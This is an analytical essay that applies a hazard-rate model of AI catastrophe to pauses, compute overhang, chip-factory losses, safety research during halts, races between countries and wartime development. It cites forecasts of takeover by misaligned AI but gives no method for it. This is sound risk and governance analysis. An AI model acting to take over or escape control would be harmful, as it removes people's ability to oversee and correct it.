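λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of λ over the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

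Suppose nobody learns anything about safety, and a developer climbs from one capability level to another at twice the usual speed. It spends half as long at each level, so it faces half the state hazard. Its step hazard per month doubles, but the climb takes half as many months, so its total step hazard is unchanged. Faster progress is therefore safer on these assumptions.

Gan takes the level of risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which the 18-month climb carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The scenario divides this equally between the two hazards and puts three quarters of it in the last three months. Gan also cites much lower estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The percentages below are therefore useful for comparing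 paths, but they are poor estimates of the actual risk.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

A developer that pauses for a year still has its current model in use. If its compute doesn't grow during the pause, it resumes at its old pace and faces the same later dangers as before, so the pause only adds a year of exposure to the current model. If the pause comes while the first model is in use, the added exposure is small, because that model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. Twelve months add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 per cent.

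If compute quadruples during the year, the developer passes the first milestones twice as fast as without the pause, and the last ones about a third faster. It therefore spends less time with each of the more dangerous models, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201, while waiting adds 0.028. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. In this model, the pause is slightly beneficial only because progress is faster afterwards.

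The benefit disappears if the pause comes late. By month 12.8 of the climb, the current model is nearly ten times as dangerous per month as the first one, and a year-long pause at that point adds as much hazard as the faster climb later avoids. A pause that starts later raises the risk. In a slower version of the scenario, with a 36-month climb, the break-even point is month 30. A government could choose to pause early, but a war or a pandemic might force a pause at any point.

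After a loss of chip factories, frontier training would probably continue on a stock of chips that no longer grows. If compute stays at its initial level, the same equations give a climb of 32 months instead of 18. If researchers learn nothing about safety, the probability of catastrophe rises to 91 per cent. The extra danger comes entirely from spending longer with each powerful model, since this case has no burst.

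General destruction would reduce some of that exposure, because the model's state hazard is based on normal use of AI. A country with a tenth of its data centres still working would run far fewer copies of a dangerous AI model. But it might give those copies more important work, such as operating weapons or repairing the power grid, so the danger might not fall by nine tenths.

### Whether speed is dangerous in itself

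The claim that faster is safer is hard to believe at extreme speeds. After a five-year pause with compute doubling every six months, Gan's equations give a one-month climb that passes the last milestone 12 times as fast as normal. If nobody had learned anything, the probability of catastrophe would supposedly fall to 59 per cent. In practice, developers who trained a long series of increasingly strong models in one month would hardly have time to notice that one of them was behaving strangely, let alone fix it.

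The weak point is the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) studies the same problem for technology in general. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that running dangerous experiments sooner does not change their total risk. But if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition riskier.

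Gan's scenario can be changed so that the monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed, scaled so that uninterrupted progress still carries a 75 per cent risk. The one-year pause with growing compute then raises the risk to about 78 per cent instead of lowering it to 70. The pause leaves the risk unchanged if hazard rises with speed to the power of about 1.65. Nobody has measured this exponent, so the model cannot show whether the burst after a short pause would help or harm. A burst as fast as the one after the five-year pause seems much more likely to harm.

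Gan identifies a dangerously fast restart as the main worry about overhang, and Bostrom's 2026 paper raises it too. Gan also reports a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. For that to happen, chips have to accumulate while frontier training is stopped. They could accumulate if a pandemic stopped training but left chip factories running, or if a government held back rebuilt data centres after a war. They would not accumulate if the factories were lost, because developers would already be using nearly every chip.

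Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", since standing still is also dangerous if a dangerous technology already exists. One reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. The 2024 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* describes a curve on which risk first rises as technology advances and later falls as societies spend more on protection. A catastrophe could interrupt this process at the worst point, because it would leave people with dangerous AI models and less money to spend on controlling them.

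### What safety researchers could learn before the restart

A burst of progress after a pause shortens the time over which AI capabilities increase, but researchers keep what they learned before it. That knowledge matters most if safety research has to be done in sequence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, because each experiment then depends on the results of the last and more chips would not make up for a lost year.

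Gan similarly assumes that a developer putting all its compute into safety research, instead of the usual 5 per cent, learns only 2.74 times as fast. In the model, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

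If the figure is right, the effect of a stall depends greatly on whether safety research continues during it. The table applies Gan's equations to a one-year halt at the start of the climb. In every row, safety research proceeds at its usual rate once development resumes.

| During the one-year halt | Months from restart to the end of the climb | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 18 | 75 per cent |
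| Compute quadruples and safety research continues | 11.2 | 52 per cent |
| Compute quadruples and safety research stops | 11.2 | 87 per cent |
| Compute stands still and safety research continues | 18 | 40 per cent |
| Compute stands still and safety research stops | 18 | 76 per cent |

The fast restart is more dangerous than uninterrupted progress only if compute grows and safety research stops during the halt. The developer then reaches the final capability level with 11 months' worth of safety knowledge instead of 18, which matters more than having less time with each model. Researchers would have to do about four and a half months' worth of normal safety work during the year-long halt for the developer to be no worse off than without it.

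A burst also cancels some of the safety benefit of a productive pause. When safety research continues, the risk is 52 per cent if compute grows and 40 per cent if it does not, because faster progress leaves less time to learn along the way. Gan's own simulations show the same pattern. If a developer moves its research compute to safety during a year-long pause, the risk is 15 per cent when it later resumes at its old pace and 20 per cent when it uses its extra compute to go faster. Both figures are far below 75 per cent, so in this scenario the lessons of the pause reduce the risk much more than the burst increases it.

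These results depend on how well old lessons apply to new models. If half of all safety knowledge becomes useless during the climb, a year-long safety pause at the start leaves a risk of about 31 per cent instead of 15. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause moves from the start of the climb to month 9.2. Even then, pausing at the start reduces the risk by 45 percentage points, compared with 48 at the best time. A badly timed stall could therefore still be useful if people used it for safety research.

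### Whether anyone would do the research

Safety research needs fewer chips than frontier training, so it is more likely to survive a catastrophe. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers learn a lot by studying models already in use. Researchers could also examine a surviving trillion-parameter model on a couple of servers. At half the usual rate, a year of work would yield six months' worth of safety knowledge, slightly more than needed to offset the burst in the table.

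A pandemic that left researchers healthy enough to work from home would probably allow at least this much safety work. They might even do more than usual if frontier training had stopped and they could use some of the idle chips. Unused compute could also accumulate during such a pandemic, so the case with the clearest danger of a burst of progress is also one in which safety work could most easily continue.

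An economic collapse is less promising for safety research. A developer that had lost most of its revenue would try to keep the staff who maintained its paid services, and would likely cut a safety team that brought in no money. Universities and charities might hire some of those researchers, but their own funds would be shrinking. But few people would be buying new chips, so the burst of progress to prepare for after the restart would be smaller.

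After a factory loss, safety researchers would keep their jobs but compete for increasingly valuable chips. Developers could sell each hour of compute at a high price or use it to build a better model instead. If a government had pooled the country's chips in one company, the amount of safety research would depend largely on how worried that government was about its own AI. Frontier progress would be slow, so a small team would have more time to keep up. In Gan's scenario, the 32-month climb carries a 63 per cent risk if safety research continues at its usual rate while compute stands still, compared with 91 per cent if nobody learns anything.

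Widespread destruction might stop safety work altogether, and could also erase some existing safety knowledge. Gan's main scenario leaves out this loss, since safety knowledge in it can grow but never shrink. A scattered team would forget how it had run its tests, and a bankrupt or bombed company might leave no usable records. If the model weights survived but the safety team did not, a new developer might be able to run a dangerous model long before understanding the precautions the original developer had used.

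Recovery could be dangerous even without a burst of rapid progress, and the speed of progress alone would not reveal the danger. In the earlier example, a developer loses nine tenths of its chips and then needs 28 months for the climb. If it learns about safety at half the usual rate, Gan's equations give an 88 per cent probability of catastrophe.

### Who restarts first

A worldwide average can hide large differences between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a case where one country starts six months behind another. Gan assumes that the follower does its own research and also closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month by picking up ideas from the leader. These borrowed ideas initially account for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

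If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because it has less left to borrow from the leader as the gap closes. If both countries stop but keep adding compute, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause. If neither country can get new chips during the pause, it stays at 12 months, so a stall that affects both countries protects a lead better than a treaty that lets them keep adding compute.

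If the destruction were uneven, a follower could overtake the leader. Gan considers a follower that secretly continues while the leader pauses for three years. The follower moves ahead after a year, but the leader still completes the climb first, at month 39.6, because its compute grew 64-fold during the pause and because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from.

Suppose a war has cut off the leader's chip supply but spared the follower's. If the leader's compute stays flat for three years and then grows at its old rate, the leader needs the full 18 months and finishes at month 54. The follower, which was six months behind when the war began, works alone and finishes at about month 48, about six months before the leader.

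A war might also slow the follower. Closed borders and secrecy would reduce the flow of ideas, and Gan finds that halving this flow lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. A rival with as much compute as the leader would be harder to stay ahead of, since it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months without borrowing any ideas.

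The order in which countries finish matters for safety if some are more careful than others. Gan assumes a hypothetical follower that accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If the first country to finish can then protect everyone, for example by intervening against unsafe development elsewhere, the modelled probability of global catastrophe is 80 per cent in a full-speed race and 7 per cent after a shared two-year pause with safety research. If each country instead has to complete development itself, the probability after the same pause is 79 per cent, because the less careful follower still goes through its most dangerous stages. A country that used a stall to make its own models safe would therefore need to share its safety methods or stop others from restarting without them.

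The number of developers could also change. After a halt that destroyed no hardware or factories, cheap, plentiful chips would let more groups afford frontier training, including some with no money for a safety team. Inspectors would find it harder to watch dozens of small companies than a few large ones. A loss of factories would instead make chips so scarce that only governments and the richest companies could afford them. That might make an agreement easier to negotiate, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power.

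Countries that wanted to extend a stall by treaty would have more time while chips were scarce. In one of Gan's examples, the monitoring needed to maintain a pause is worth its cost to countries until month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubles every three. After general destruction, the stock of chips could grow very quickly from a small base once factories reopened. The best time to negotiate would therefore be before the new chips arrived, though governments might have many more urgent problems then.

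### War and hurried development

The largest danger may come from the political effects of a catastrophe, as Brian Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He expects that most catastrophes would not kill everyone but would make war more likely. War tends to bring heavy public investment in technology, greater willingness to take risks to be first, and hostility that makes cooperation difficult.

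His main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. Later programmes also followed conflicts, including Pakistan's after its defeat by India in 1971. These examples show that frightened governments will pay enormous sums for a decisive weapon. They are weaker evidence of how quickly a country could act after losing its industry, since the United States built its bomb with its factories intact and its scientists safe from attack.

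In terms of Gan's model, a hurried government would put more compute into capability research and less into safety. It might also accept a hazard that a peacetime government would have refused. These choices would raise the risk at any speed of progress, including during a slow recovery from widespread destruction. If the government also had a large stock of unused chips, it could make these choices during a burst of rapid progress.

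Tomasik concedes that a catastrophe might give people more time to think about the dangers of AI by depressing the economy and slowing technology. But he adds that prosperity also gives people the leisure to think about such things, better tools for monitoring technology and fewer reasons to fight. The net effect seems very unclear to him. In the table above, a year of delay without any safety work has zero or negative value, which supports his caution.

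Catastrophes can also bring enemies together. Tomasik cites the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems neither could solve alone. Governments likewise founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. He calls the idea that danger encourages cooperation extremely speculative, and thinks wars more often lead to further wars.

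His essay predates modern AI companies, and he expected governments to build or control the most advanced systems. Unusually, he judges futures mainly by how much suffering they contain. In 2015 he added a note saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI. That change followed from his ethics and does not affect the link between war and hurried development.

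The link is strongest for a war between the countries that lead in AI. A pandemic gives governments a common threat and less reason to fear one another, although they may still argue over its origin or medical supplies. A pandemic is therefore more likely than a war to end in an agreement about how to restart. It is also more likely to leave behind the unused chips that would make such an agreement necessary.
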